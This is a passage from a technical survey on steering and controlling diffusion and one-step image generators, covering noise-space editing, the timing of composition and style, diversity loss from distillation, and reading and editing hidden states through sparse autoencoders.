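A run that already fits the prompt has a large q and gets a guidance strength close to 1, while a run that is drifting away from the prompt gets a much higher strength. On ImageNet at 512 pixels, this method clearly beat standard guidance and performed about as well as a simpler rule that applies guidance only at middle times. Adjusting guidance to the state therefore helped compared with a constant w, but a well-chosen schedule provided much of the same improvement.

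A plain one-step generator cannot vary guidance on a planned schedule or adjust it in response to how a particular run is going. *Guidance Is a Field, Not a Scalar* (2026) makes this point about one-step video models, which have no trajectory along which guidance could vary. It proposes building the schedule into training, which restores the planned variation but not the adjustment to individual runs.

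### The same image from another starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, a one-step generator may still be able to reach the images that midway corrections can reach. The argument below is derived from the composition rule for flow maps, not from experiments.

Suppose a sampler follows an exact trajectory from noise ε to the state x_t, and someone replaces that state with x′_t. The sampler continues and produces Φ(x′_t, t, 0). The same equation can also run the other way, from x′_t back to t = 1, which gives a replacement noise:

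ε′ = Φ(x′_t, t, 1)

Now start from ε′ and make no edit. By the composition rule,

Φ(ε′, 1, 0) = Φ(Φ(ε′, 1, t), t, 0) = Φ(x′_t, t, 0)

The result is the same image. A one-step generator that computes Φ(ε, 1, 0) exactly would make it in one evaluation.

In the two-point case, changing the state at t = 0.5 from 0.30 to −0.30 makes the run end at −1. The reverse flow map takes −0.30 back to a starting noise of −0.37, so flipping the sign at t = 0.5 is the same as flipping the sign of the starting noise.

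One replacement noise is enough for several edits, because nothing before the last edited state affects what comes after it. If the user changes the prompt halfway, both the reverse run and the one-step generator have to use the new prompt. Gaussian noise gives every state some probability. Under the usual smoothness conditions, every state at a time above 0 therefore has a replacement noise, so the set of reachable images need not shrink.

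The closest published result concerns whole populations instead of single edits. Wang, Barreau and colleagues (2025), in *Source-Guided Flow Matching*, consider a cost J and want each image to appear with its old probability multiplied by e^(−J), up to a constant. They prove that it is enough to reweight the starting noise:

p′(ε) ∝ p(ε) · exp(−J(Φ(ε, 1, 0)))

The velocity field does not change. In the two-point case, drawing positive noise three times as often as negative noise gives three times as many +1s as −1s.

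Something similar works approximately with real models. *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* (2024) took guided Stable Diffusion 1.5 images for 10,000 prompts and used inversion to find noises that would reproduce them without guidance. Each recovered noise was much closer to its original starting noise than two random noises are to each other, and the differences were mostly in broad, low-frequency patterns. A fairly small change to the starting noise could thus replace a whole run of corrections. But the inversion was approximate, and its errors were large enough that the researchers chose not to train directly on the recovered noises.

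### Where the equivalence breaks down

The derivation assumes that no randomness enters after the start. With a sampler that adds the right amount of fresh noise, a state of −0.3 at t = 0.5 leads to −1 in 77 percent of runs. No starting noise can produce that rate in the same sampler, because every start at t = 1 leads to −1 in half the runs. So a midway edit can achieve something in this sampler that a changed start cannot. A one-step generator could still match the 77 percent across many samples by drawing negative noise for 77 percent of them.

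It also assumes that the one-step generator maps each noise sample to the same image as the multi-step sampler does. A student trained by matching distributions of images need not do this. Some other noise sample may then produce the right image, but the teacher's reverse flow map no longer gives that noise.

Some replacement noises are extremely improbable. Suppose an edit moves the two-point state at t = 0.5 to 3. The matching starting noise is about 5.1, and a Gaussian random number exceeds that about once in seven million draws. An exact flow map would still return +1, but a trained network's output could be anything, because such inputs almost never occur in training. Crude image edits carry the same risk. A smooth patch painted onto a noisy x_t lacks the grain that noisy states normally have, and the starting noise that would produce it is unlikely to look like ordinary noise.

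Small errors in the noise can also cause large errors in the image. Wang, Barreau and colleagues show that the image error is at most e^L times the noise error, where L measures how sharply the velocity differs between neighbouring states. This factor can be very large near a boundary between two outcomes, where, for example, starting noises of 0.01 and −0.01 end at opposite data points.

Finally, replacing the starting noise cannot produce an output outside the model's range. No starting noise makes the two-point generator produce grey, and neither does any edit before t = 0 if the exact flow then runs to the end. Someone who wants grey can still paint the finished pixel.

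### Knowing which noise to choose

Even where the equivalence holds, it proves only that a suitable noise exists. Calculating ε′ requires x′_t, and choosing x′_t normally requires seeing x_t first. A user who has only the one-step generator sees nothing until the image is finished. They can then use what they see to try another noise, but each correction requires generating a whole new image and may change everything in it.

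The preview's blur also makes it useful for control. At t = 0.5 and x_t = 0.3, a small change in the state changes the clean-image estimate by 1.42 times as much, so a program steering toward −1 can use this gradient to push the state down. The exact one-step map outputs +1 for all positive noise, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump and provides no such direction. Real generators are smoother, and gradients through them can be useful. But when the choice between two kinds of image is abrupt, an average of both outcomes can be a better guide than the finished result.

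An edit made after a sampler has settled the composition but not the texture can change the texture while leaving the composition mostly intact. Some change to the starting noise would have the same effect, but inspecting the noise alone doesn't reveal which one.

The clearest measured loss comes from proteins. *SPID* (2025) distils a model that generates protein backbones, the chains of repeating atoms that run the length of a protein, excluding the side chains that distinguish one amino acid from another. A backbone counts as designable if some amino-acid sequence is likely to fold into it. The sampler gets good backbones by rescaling the random noise it injects at each intermediate step, but a one-step generator has no such steps, and only 0.4 percent of its backbones were designable. Rescaling the starting noise, the only form of rescaling still available, left the rate at or near zero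 at every setting tried. Adding steps without rescaling wasn't enough either, as 37 percent of backbones were designable with 20 steps.

This supports the premise that nothing else serves the same purpose, but only for one substitute, changing the size of the starting noise. The experiment did not search for specific starting noises that work well. Images may also behave differently, since Ho and Salimans note that reducing the noise in each sampling step makes a diffusion model's images blurry.

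Other results are evidence against the premise. *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization* (2026) steers one-step robot controllers through their noise input. *Distilling Drifting Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* also gives a way around the incompatibility it mentions. It adds a small head that turns a middle layer's hidden state into a rough image, and the generator pushes its final output away from that image.

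For discrete data such as text, using fewer steps can even make control easier. A multi-step discrete generator makes random choices at every step, and guidance has to work through all of them. *Coupling Models for One-Step Discrete Generation* (2026) instead applies guidance directly to the final probabilities and achieves a better trade-off between quality and compute than a multi-step baseline.

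## When composition and style are decided, in many steps and in few

Intermediate states help with control only if they reveal something about the final image while a modest change can still alter it. Researchers have tested whether they do in real models by decoding hidden states, switching the prompt partway through a run, and tracking how the clean-image estimate develops, and the condition mostly holds. But a rough layout is already readable in the first evaluation, so a trajectory isn't needed to see it.

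### Layout in the first evaluation

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older text-to-image model, over runs of 50 steps. The single numbers in a hidden state rarely mean anything to a person. The researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite hidden states as sums of a few learned features, many of which people can interpret. If h is the list of 1,280 numbers that one block of layers adds to the hidden state at one position in the image, then

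z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(h − b)))

h ≈ W_dec z + b

Here z has 5,120 entries, one for each feature. ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and TopK keeps only the 10 or 20 largest. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in the hidden state. The training data came from 200,000 prompts, and there were separate autoencoders for t = 1, 0.5 and 0. In the network's middle block, they reproduced only 51 to 63 percent of the hidden state's variance.

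To name the features, the researchers generated images for another 40,000 prompts and used software to outline and label the objects in them. They gave a feature an object's name if the feature was active in roughly the same places as the object. They then took 5,000 further prompts and tried to predict where each object in the prompt would end up in the image, using the features from a single time step.

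The score is the area that the predicted and actual outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together. At the first evaluation, the middle block scored about 0.26. Two boxes of equal size get that score when each covers 41 percent of the other, so the prediction gives a rough location but not a usable outline. By t = 0.5 the score had nearly levelled off, partly because the software's own outlines were imperfect.

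The clean-image estimate at t = 1 showed no trace of the scene, as expected, because it averages over every image that fits the prompt. The hidden states can still contain a layout, because the network receives the noise as well as the prompt. Training pushes the network to remove the differences between noise samples from its output, but earlier layers can keep them. Someone who watches only these previews will therefore learn the layout later than someone who can read the hidden states.

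An operator with the right tools can read a rough layout from the network's first evaluation, before the sampler has updated the state, and the other 49 evaluations only sharpen it. This weakens one reason for wanting many steps. But Tinaz and colleagues studied only a multi-step network, so their result doesn't show that a one-step generator's hidden states are equally readable.

The paper gives no score for a guess from the prompt alone, so some of the 0.26 could come from where objects typically appear. Palm trees behind a group of people, for example, usually reach the top of the picture.

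### What an edit can change at each stage

Features that predict the layout may still have no influence on it, so Tinaz and colleagues also edited them. To move an object into one quadrant of the image, they strengthened its features there and weakened them everywhere else:

inside the quadrant: h′ = h + β‖z‖ Σ f_c

elsewhere: h′ = h − Σ f_c

Each f_c is the direction of a feature that carries the object's name, and β sets the strength. To change the style, they added one feature, such as one for a cartoon look, at every position. They compared edits in an early stage (t from 1 to 0.6), a middle stage (0.6 to 0.2) and a final stage (0.2 to 0).

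| Stage | Object in the requested quadrant | Style edits that raised similarity to the target | Average rise in similarity | Visible change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

The object test used ten objects and four quadrants, so chance accuracy was 25 percent. The style test used 1,000 prompts and three targets (cartoon, painting, and sea with sand). Similarity to the target was measured with CLIP, a network that can compare images with text.

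Edits moved objects reliably only in the early stage. In the middle stage, the same kind of edit distorted the picture or changed what was already in it. In one case, strengthening "book" in a corner turned a teacup into a book and left the original book where it was. Early style edits rearranged the scene without giving it the style, middle ones changed the style and kept the composition, and final ones altered only texture. The success rates overstate how well the early and final style edits worked, because any rise in similarity counted as a success. The average rise separates the stages more clearly.

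The object edits used a β of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, so some of the early advantage may come from the strength of the edit rather than its timing. The style edits allow a fairer comparison because their strengths were closer, at 8, 10 and 10.

Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the early object edits needed so much force because the original content leaked around them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a U-Net, so its skip connections copy the output of early layers directly to late ones, bypassing the edited middle block. Classifier-free guidance also runs the network without the prompt, which gives the original content another route to the output. With such leakage, a failed edit is weak evidence that no edit could have worked at that stage.

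A test that doesn't use the hidden states, from *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues, 2025), gives somewhat different timing. The researchers started each run with a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and switched partway to one with an added concept, such as "an old person". A vision-language model then checked whether the finished image showed the concept. They tested about 800 combinations of concept and setting on five models.

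Style, colour, weather, season and time of day had to be added early. Age and gender could be added around the middle, and accessories later still. On a scale where 1 is pure noise, adding an accessory worked half the time at 0.41 for SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, and at 0.53 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, had to be added earlier than ordinary ones, such as a cat in a living room.

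So style is settled early in one experiment and is easiest to change midway in the other, partly because the tests measure different things. A new prompt stays in force until the end of the run, so switching earlier can only help, and Sammani and colleagues are measuring the latest point at which something can be added. An early-stage edit to the hidden states stops at t = 0.6, and the remaining steps follow the original prompt and can undo it. Adding a feature directly may also have a stronger effect than adding a word to the prompt. Neither result supports the idea that style is decided at a fixed moment. The timing also varies by model. The two flow-matching models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX Dev, generally fixed concepts earlier than the older diffusion models.

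Sammani and colleagues used this timing to edit images, switching the prompt at the moment when a concept of that kind takes hold in half the runs. On 88 pairs of prompts, their edits stayed closer to the original image and matched the requested changes better than those of two existing editing methods. A plain one-step generator has no intermediate step at which to switch the prompt.

Fifty denoising states give much less information about an image than fifty independent observations would. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, recorded one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six times, ten steps apart. A linear formula could predict 67 percent of the variance in the later recordings from the recording before. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the first recording and on the part of each later one that the formula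 failed to predict, so that its features would mark when new content appears. This new content may well be what matters for control, because variance in a hidden state doesn't measure importance for the picture. But a sampler with far fewer steps could probably expose most of the same content as the full run.

### The estimate over time, and a missing cat

Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, followed the clean-image estimate instead. They prompted SDXL for a dog and a cat sitting on a sofa. Partway through the run, the estimate showed a cat's face, but later steps removed it, and the finished picture contained only a dog.

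A less dramatic explanation is that the estimate is an average, so a cat's face in it means that many of the clean images compatible with the current state had a cat there. If the sampler added no fresh noise, the run was going to end without a cat from the start. The preview was still useful, because a viewer could have learned very little from the noisy state itself, and someone who saw the face fade could have intervened. But this single example doesn't show how often previews reveal a failure in time to prevent it.

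Gandikota and Bau then compared SDXL with four distilled versions of it: Turbo, Lightning, LCM and DMD2. They generated images from captions in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and measured how far each estimate was from the finished image. For this they used DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of similarity. The distilled models' estimates had much of the final structure after one step. The base model took about 30 percent of its steps, roughly 15 out of 50, to get equally close.

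Training explains some of this gap, since only the base model's estimates start out as blurry averages. The comparison therefore shows when a preview becomes readable, which may be later than when the image is fixed. One step is a quarter of a four-step run, so the two models are not far apart as a share of the run. For control, the number of chances to intervene matters more than that share. The base model's operator can look and intervene about 15 times before the structure is clear, whereas the student's structure is already clear after the first step.

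### Different noise, similar pictures

Distilled models also tend to produce similar pictures for the same prompt, whatever the starting noise. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) distinguishes this from mode dropping, in which a model fails to produce some kinds of image in a data set. A model can cover many subjects across many prompts and still generate nearly the same car each time it is prompted for one.

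Gandikota and Bau measured how varied each model's images were by generating 100 images for each of five prompts and averaging the DreamSim distance between pairs. SDXL scored 0.337 and the four-step DMD2 student scored 0.264, a drop of 22 percent. They then built a hybrid that uses SDXL for the first of the four steps and the student for the other three, and it scored 0.350. The hybrid's images were more varied than SDXL's on three of the prompts (a puppy, a futuristic city and Van Gogh art) and less varied on the other two (a beach at sunset and a person).

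| Sampler | Steps | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 50 | 12.74 | 24.74 | 31.83 | 9.22 |
| DMD2 student | 4 | 15.52 | 27.20 | 31.69 | 0.64 |
| Hybrid | 4 | 10.79 | 26.13 | 32.12 | 0.64 |
| Student without its first step | 3 | 10.12 | 24.69 | 31.71 | 0.53 |

The Inception Score rewards images that are individually recognizable and collectively varied, and the CLIP score measures the match to the prompt. The hybrid takes no longer than the student because it uses the same number of evaluations, but both models have to be in memory. (The paper's introduction credits DMD2 with a better FID than SDXL, which its own table contradicts.)

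The result could have come from any use of the base model, so Gandikota and Bau also tried the reverse, with the student taking the first step and the base model doing the rest. This took 6.61 seconds and gave a diversity of 0.251, no better than the student alone. They label this comparison as covering one prompt, "image of a car", but its figures for the student and the hybrid are identical to the five-prompt averages. One of the labels may be wrong, though the direction of the result is still clear. The hybrid also restored nearly all the lost variety in two other pairs of models, raising diversity from 0.198 to 0.339 for PixArt and from 0.171 to 0.294 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, though on a single prompt.

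It is natural to conclude that the base model makes more varied decisions in its first step. The formulas for a single step suggest otherwise. At t = 1, an exact model's estimate is the same average image m for every starting noise. With four equal steps and the linear mixture, the base model's step then leads to

x_0.75 = 0.75 ε + 0.25 m

Two runs with different noise still differ as much as two noisy states at that time can. The base model has fixed almost none of the image's structure, which the student's second evaluation then determines. This would also explain why skipping the student's first step altogether increases variety, as Gandikota and Bau found, though with some loss of quality. If so, variety increases because the structure is fixed later. Real models only approximate the average, so the calculation makes this account plausible but does not prove it.

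Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, repeated the replacement on a four-step student of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, letting the teacher cover the student's first interval in several small steps. Diversity, measured as one minus the average similarity of image features, rose from 0.214 to 0.312 and increased for 98 of 100 prompts. Replacing only the first interval gave 91 percent of the gain available from replacing more intervals. The new score exceeded the teacher's own 0.269, which isn't necessarily good, because images that stray from the prompt also raise it.

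Researchers disagree about why the students lose variety. Gandikota and Bau attribute the loss to the squared error used in some kinds of distillation. If the teacher's output is partly random, the student learns its average and loses the variation. In a model that predicts noise, variance lost in the prediction is multiplied by t²/(1 − t)² in the clean-image estimate. That factor is 1 at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.75, and it grows without limit as t approaches 1. The argument fits SDXL-Turbo, which learned from a random teacher. Gandikota and Bau acknowledge that it doesn't cover DMD, whose teacher is deterministic. They suggest that DMD students lose variety because they are trained on too few of the teacher's images.

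Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis*, attribute the lost diversity to the DMD loss itself, which only weakly penalizes the student for missing kinds of image. They train the student's first step to reach a state from early in the teacher's run and apply the DMD loss only to the later steps. When Tang and colleagues tested this method on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, diversity rose from 0.214 to 0.282 but FID worsened from 37.4 to 43.3. On the newer 3.5 Medium, both improved.

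A much smaller repair gives the best evidence on the cause. Tang and colleagues froze the finished student and added a constant to each block's output in the first step only. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, this added 72,192 parameters to a network of two billion. They trained these constants to match the teacher's average velocity over the first interval, the kind of quantity MeanFlow learns. Diversity rose to 0.294 and FID improved from 37.4 to 33.5, while two scores that predict human preference fell by about 1 percent. On a student of FLUX Dev, the method closed 90 percent of the gap to the teacher.

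The constants are the same for every prompt and every noise sample, so they can't create variety. They change how the frozen network responds to the noise. A single evaluation from pure noise can therefore preserve the differences between runs. The small number of steps is not enough to explain the loss of variety, and training seems to be the larger cause. However, the repaired evaluation only has to produce a partly noisy state, which three more evaluations turn into a picture.

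### Why the base model's controls still work

Distillation might also have destroyed the concepts needed for variety. To check, Gandikota and Bau took controls trained on SDXL and applied them to the four students without retraining. One kind, Concept Sliders, changes a single attribute such as age or smiling. A slider is a small addition to the network's weights:

W′ = W + s · BA

W is a weight matrix, A and B are thin matrices fitted to the attribute during training, and s is the slider's position.

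The age and smile sliders each raised the CLIP score for their attribute by 20 percent on SDXL. On the students, the age slider raised it by 18 to 27 percent and the smile slider by 14 to 34 percent. Adapters for styles such as watercolour and crayon also transferred. Controls trained on students worked on SDXL too, except in the case of LCM, on which the researchers had trouble training them.

The transfer probably works because the students began as copies of SDXL. Distillation changed their weights, but if a direction in a layer still represents roughly the same thing, adding the same BA has roughly the same effect. Nothing would lead a student trained from scratch to use the same directions, so the transfer may not work in one-step generators that have no teacher.

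The most relevant test used SliderSpace, a method that finds the main ways a model's images vary when only the noise changes and turns each into a slider. For the prompt "car", the 32nd such direction raised the CLIP score by 31 percent on SDXL and by 29 to 31 percent on the students. The students can therefore still draw these variations when a slider changes their weights, though they rarely do so from different noise alone. Because the slider adds weights of its own, the test doesn't prove that every variation survived in the students, but it makes a general loss of concepts unlikely.

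Distillation mostly preserves the model's concepts and the controls that act on its weights and need no intermediate state, but it removes the ability to choose when a control takes effect. With a 50-step sampler, a user can switch on a slider after the layout has settled and leave the composition mostly unchanged. In a one-step generator, the slider has to act during the same evaluation that sets the layout.

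### When the first step is also the last

The hybrid method needs at least two steps, and its main results come from students that use four. It can't combine the base model with a one-step student, because only one of them can take the step. The base model would produce a blurry average, and the student would produce the same image it does without the method.

*STRIDE* (Yadav, Garg and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the hybrid and tries to increase variety within the single evaluation. The method adds smooth random patterns to the hidden states of FLUX-schnell, but only along the directions in which those states already vary most. Across 2,000 COCO captions, this lowered the average similarity between images for the same caption from 0.738 to 0.683. The match to the caption and a measure of realism similar to FID improved slightly, while a human-preference score fell a little.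 Adding smooth noise to the input instead lowered the similarity further, to 0.661, but made the images less realistic and matched the captions less well.

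## What can be read and changed inside a single pass

A one-step generator's network runs a dozen or more blocks of layers in sequence, and each block outputs a hidden state. Someone with the weights can pause the program after any block, read the hidden state, change it and run the remaining blocks. Whether this can replace the denoising trajectory depends on how much of the final image can be read from a hidden state and whether changes to it have predictable effects.

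### A picture after every block

Most recent generators are transformers. They cut the noisy input into small patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers, and pass these lists through blocks that each add something to them. At the end, a small output layer called the head turns each list into a patch of velocity. The lists keep the same length throughout, so the head also accepts the hidden state after any earlier block. Asiimwe and colleagues used this to look inside one-step generators. For the hidden state h_i after block i, they compute

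v_i = W_out(h_i)

x̃_i = ε − v_i

W_out is the head, with its usual time and label inputs, and the second line is the ordinary clean-image estimate at t = 1. L is the last block, so x̃_L is the generator's actual output. For an earlier block i, x̃_i is what the generator would have produced without the remaining blocks. The method requires no training and leaves the generator unchanged. Researchers who study language models call it the "logit lens". The method doesn't carry over directly to a U-Net such as SDXL, because its hidden states change size as they pass through the network.

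In FLUX-schnell and in a MeanFlow model with 12 blocks, the decoded pictures sharpened from block to block. Asiimwe and colleagues measured how far each picture was from the final one, as a share of the largest distance in the same run, and averaged this over 32 runs. The distance fell almost steadily in both models. In a drifting model the same size as the MeanFlow model, it did not fall as systematically, and recognizable structure appeared mainly in the later blocks.

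The head learned to decode only the last hidden state, so the sharpening might have been an artefact of applying it to earlier blocks. Asiimwe and colleagues therefore fitted a separate linear map to reproduce the head's output from the last hidden state of FLUX-schnell, and applied it to the earlier blocks without refitting it. This map gave nearly the same curve as the head. With a random linear map, the distance from the final picture stayed near its maximum until the last few blocks, and it reached zero only because the measure compares every run with its own last picture.

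The random map shows that not every linear readout produces the pattern. The fitted map is a weaker check because it was trained to match the head's outputs, so the two were likely to give similar outputs on other hidden states.

### How much of this is denoising

A picture can approach its final form without any noise leaving it. To test for denoising specifically, Asiimwe and colleagues tried to describe each decoded picture as a mixture of the final picture and the starting noise:

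x̃_i ≈ α_i x̃_L + σ_i ε

Each block has one pair of coefficients, the same for all runs. The coefficients were fitted on 179 of the 256 runs recorded for each model and tested on the other 77. The error is the squared remainder divided by the squared distance between x̃_i and the final picture, so an error of 1 means the mixture does no better than the final picture alone. The error averaged about 0.10 for MeanFlow and 0.47 for the drifting model. FLUX-schnell and a shortcut model also fitted well. In the drifting model, σ_i was close to zero at every block, so its decoded pictures contained no identifiable share of the starting noise.

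In a sampler's state x_t, the weights of image and noise both lie between 0 and 1, but at block 4 of the MeanFlow model, the image weight α was 2.18 and the noise weight σ was −6.04. The picture decoded there therefore contains about six times the starting noise, with its sign reversed. Since v_i = ε − x̃_i, the head's output at that block is roughly 7.04 ε − 2.18 x̃_L, whereas the finished network outputs ε − x̃_L. The early readout greatly overstates the noise, and later blocks correct it. Asiimwe and colleagues conclude that depth follows its own schedule. They found a similar mismatch in a toy data set of eight clusters, where a one-step student and its 64-step teacher approached the same endpoint but may have taken different routes.

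A large σ_i also makes a low error easier to get. Suppose the finished latent and the noise each have a variance of about 1 and are roughly uncorrelated. The difference between the mixture at block 4 and the final picture then has a variance of about 38, nearly all of it from noise. If the error at that block is close to the average of 0.10, the unexplained part has a variance of about 4, four times that of the finished picture. Subtracting the known noise and rescaling would give a preview whose error is almost as large as the picture. The problem shrinks at later blocks, where σ_i is closer to zero. The low average error is therefore good evidence that the noise leaves the readout in an orderly way, but it doesn't show that a viewer could recognize the image a third of the way through the network.

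The comparison with drifting models also has a weakness. A MeanFlow network outputs a velocity, which the program subtracts from ε, so noise enters every decoded picture and the network has to cancel it. A drifting network outputs the image directly, so its readout has no added noise. Asiimwe and colleagues did test another difference, the centring step in the normalization layers, and found that removing it from MeanFlow and adding it to the drifting model made almost no difference. But the output format could still explain part of the contrast that they attribute to training on times. A MeanFlow model that outputs images would help to separate the two explanations.

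### When the requested result is still noisy

Asiimwe and colleagues found that when FLUX-schnell and SANA-Sprint run in four steps, the decoded pictures sharpen across the blocks within each evaluation. The first evaluation takes the sampler only from t = 1 to t = 0.75, but the clean picture decoded from its last block is already close to the finished image. This fits the earlier finding that distilled models show much of the final structure after one step.

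A user can also ask MeanFlow for a state that is still noisy. The readout becomes

x̃_(r,i) = x_t − (t − r) v_i

Here the decoded pictures first became cleaner than the requested state, and then the later blocks added noise back. Similarly, in the middle blocks of a shortcut model, the balance of coarse and fine detail moved towards that of a clean image and then moved back.

Asiimwe and colleagues suggest that the network first estimates the clean image and then adjusts it to the requested time. The MeanFlow identity makes this plausible. Its first term, the velocity at x_t, depends on the clean-image estimate, and only the correction term depends on r, the time at which the jump ends. A network trained on many pairs of times could therefore reuse the first term. The composition rule for flow maps would also allow an intermediate step at the clean image, but as they point out, it allows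 one at any other time too.

The fitted coefficients suggest that the decoded picture may pass through a noise-free point only because the early readouts are too large, whether or not any stage of the network computes a clean picture. For a jump from t = 1 to r = 0.5, the program subtracts only half of v_i, so the weight of the noise in the readout is ½(1 + σ_i) instead of σ_i. As σ_i rises from −6 to 0, this weight goes from −2.5 to 0.5, passing through 0. Asiimwe and colleagues fitted σ_i only for the full jump to t = 0, so this simpler explanation is untested. Until someone rules it out, the pattern is weak evidence that a clean image exists halfway through the network.

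### One block in place of twenty-four

If the blocks all perform versions of the same operation, a single block should be able to replace them. Asiimwe and colleagues replaced the 24 blocks of a larger MeanFlow model with one block that runs 24 times, with an extra input indicating which position in the network it is filling. They used only noise and class labels to train it to reproduce the original hidden states in sequence. They then trained it further on Fréchet distances, a method Yang and colleagues introduced.

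| Original model | Original parameters | Original FID | Parameters with one shared block | FID | FID after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanFlow, 24 blocks | 459 million | 4.0 | 27.6 million | 11.7 | 4.9 |
| MeanFlow, 12 blocks | 131 million | 6.2 | 16.0 million | 15.6 | 8.2 |
| Drifting, 12 blocks | 133 million | 1.75 | 15.8 million | 47.1 | – |

The last column makes the small models look better than they should, because their further training targets the same features that FID uses, and the original models had no such training. The drifting model's 47.1 is fairly compared with the 15.6 of the MeanFlow model of the same size. The drifting model's score worsened far more, although it started out better, but the two were trained somewhat differently. The magnitude of the drifting model's hidden states grows about 141-fold from the first block to the last, compared with 23-fold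 for MeanFlow, so the researchers trained its shared block to match only the direction of those states.

In a separate experiment on the small images of CIFAR-10, removing the position input from a shared block raised the FID from 21.27 to 45.45. The repeated operation therefore changes with depth, much as a denoising network's output changes with t. But a model can't take larger steps through its layers than it was trained to take. A model with two shared blocks, trained to apply them 24 times in total, reached an FID of 4.04, whereas running the same model with 12 applications gave 475. A model trained for 12 applications reached 5.25.

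This regularity might make a network easier to study, because a tool fitted to one block would be more likely to work on the next. But it is not evidence that the network can be controlled, since a network can compress well even if nobody knows how to change its hidden states usefully.

### The picture and the hidden state behind it

Editing a decoded picture, like painting over a diffusion preview, doesn't change the output, because the next block takes the hidden state as its input. In the smaller MeanFlow model, the hidden state has 768 numbers per patch and the decoded latent has only 16. Many different hidden states therefore give the same picture, and the head can't convert an edited picture back into one of them. MeanFlow could start another run from the edited picture after a program adds noise to it, but that takes a second evaluation.

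Generation can resume from the hidden state itself, because a program can copy it, change it and run the remaining blocks. Asiimwe and colleagues read and compressed the layers but did not try steering through them. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports their finding but still describes a one-step map as one that "leaves no trajectory to guide". The guidance method in *Distilling Drifting Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* comes closer to steering by a readout, but it corrects only the final output and leaves the later blocks to run as usual.

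### Switching features on and off

Other researchers have changed the hidden states without first turning them into pictures. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied SDXL Turbo, which can run in one to four steps. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that take in the prompt. The researchers disabled these one at a time and chose the four that most affected the image. They then generated images in one step for 1.5 million captions, recorded what each chosen block added to the hidden state, and trained a sparse autoencoder for each block. Their best autoencoders had 5,120 features, with up to 160 active at one position.

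The researchers switch a feature on much as Tinaz and colleagues do, by adding its direction to what the block contributes. The strength can vary across the image, and their app lets a user paint the area with a brush. For example, painting a "tiger texture" feature over a cat's face gives the cat a tiger's fur.

The table lists the four blocks in the order the network runs them. To see how local the features are, Surkov and colleagues added ten times a feature's own activation and measured how much the pixels changed, on a scale with a maximum of 765.

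| Block | Apparent role | Change where the feature was active | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | 129 | 106 |
| mid.0 | Unclear, perhaps abstract relations | 60 | 30 |
| up.0.0 | Local detail | 89 | 37 |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style | 99 | 35 |

(The paper's caption gives the last two columns in the opposite order, but the paper's text supports the order used here.) Changing a composition feature alters the whole image, while changing a texture feature mostly affects the area where that feature was active. The features of up.0.1 also respond to narrower ranges of colour than features of the other blocks do, and they produce texture-like pictures when the researchers switch them on with an empty prompt.

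A single pass offers no choice of denoising step at which to intervene, but choosing which block to edit restores some control over timing. The composition block runs before the style block, up.0.1, so an edit confined to up.0.1 comes after much of the layout has formed. Surkov and colleagues note that earlier work on diffusion models also found layout forming before style. A slider could separate style from layout in this way only if its developer restricted it to certain layers.

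Even when the roles of the blocks are known, a feature may work only on some prompts. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders mostly on one-step runs of FLUX-schnell. They could steer images with a feature only if the prompt was already related to it. An anime-style feature changed the image for "A cartoon" but had no effect on "A person". They suspect that features in later layers have little influence unless earlier layers have prepared a suitable image. For their examples, they ran seven steps and steered only the first five, because steering all seven caused visible artefacts.

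### Moving a pig into a bunny

To measure control more systematically, Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark in which they move features from one image to another. Each pair of images starts from the same noise and uses prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with a bunny. The researchers use software to outline the animal in each image, then pick the features whose average share of the activity inside the outlines differs most between the two. They then rerun the bunny prompt, subtracting bunny features and adding pig features. The benchmark has 296 such pairs in nine categories, including changes of object, pose, colour, background and style.

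A good edit should bring the image closer to the new prompt without changing more than necessary. The researchers measured closeness to the prompt with CLIP and the amount of change with LPIPS, a network-based measure of visible difference. They compared transferring features with two simpler methods. One transfers individual neurons, of which each block has 51,200. The other transfers everything the blocks add inside the outlines, without breaking it down into features.

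For the same amount of visible change, the features gave a better match to the new prompt in eight of the nine categories. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often moved to another part of the picture. Features from up.0.1 were the most useful for changes of colour, material, background and style, and features from up.0.0 for the rest. The chosen features rarely came from the composition block, although its effects were strong in the researchers' own trials. This may be because the paired prompts and shared noise already give the two images similar compositions.

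The whole-block method was also highly effective, and transferring more and more features gives almost the same result. The sparse autoencoder therefore mainly allows finer selection, since the hidden states can be controlled without it.

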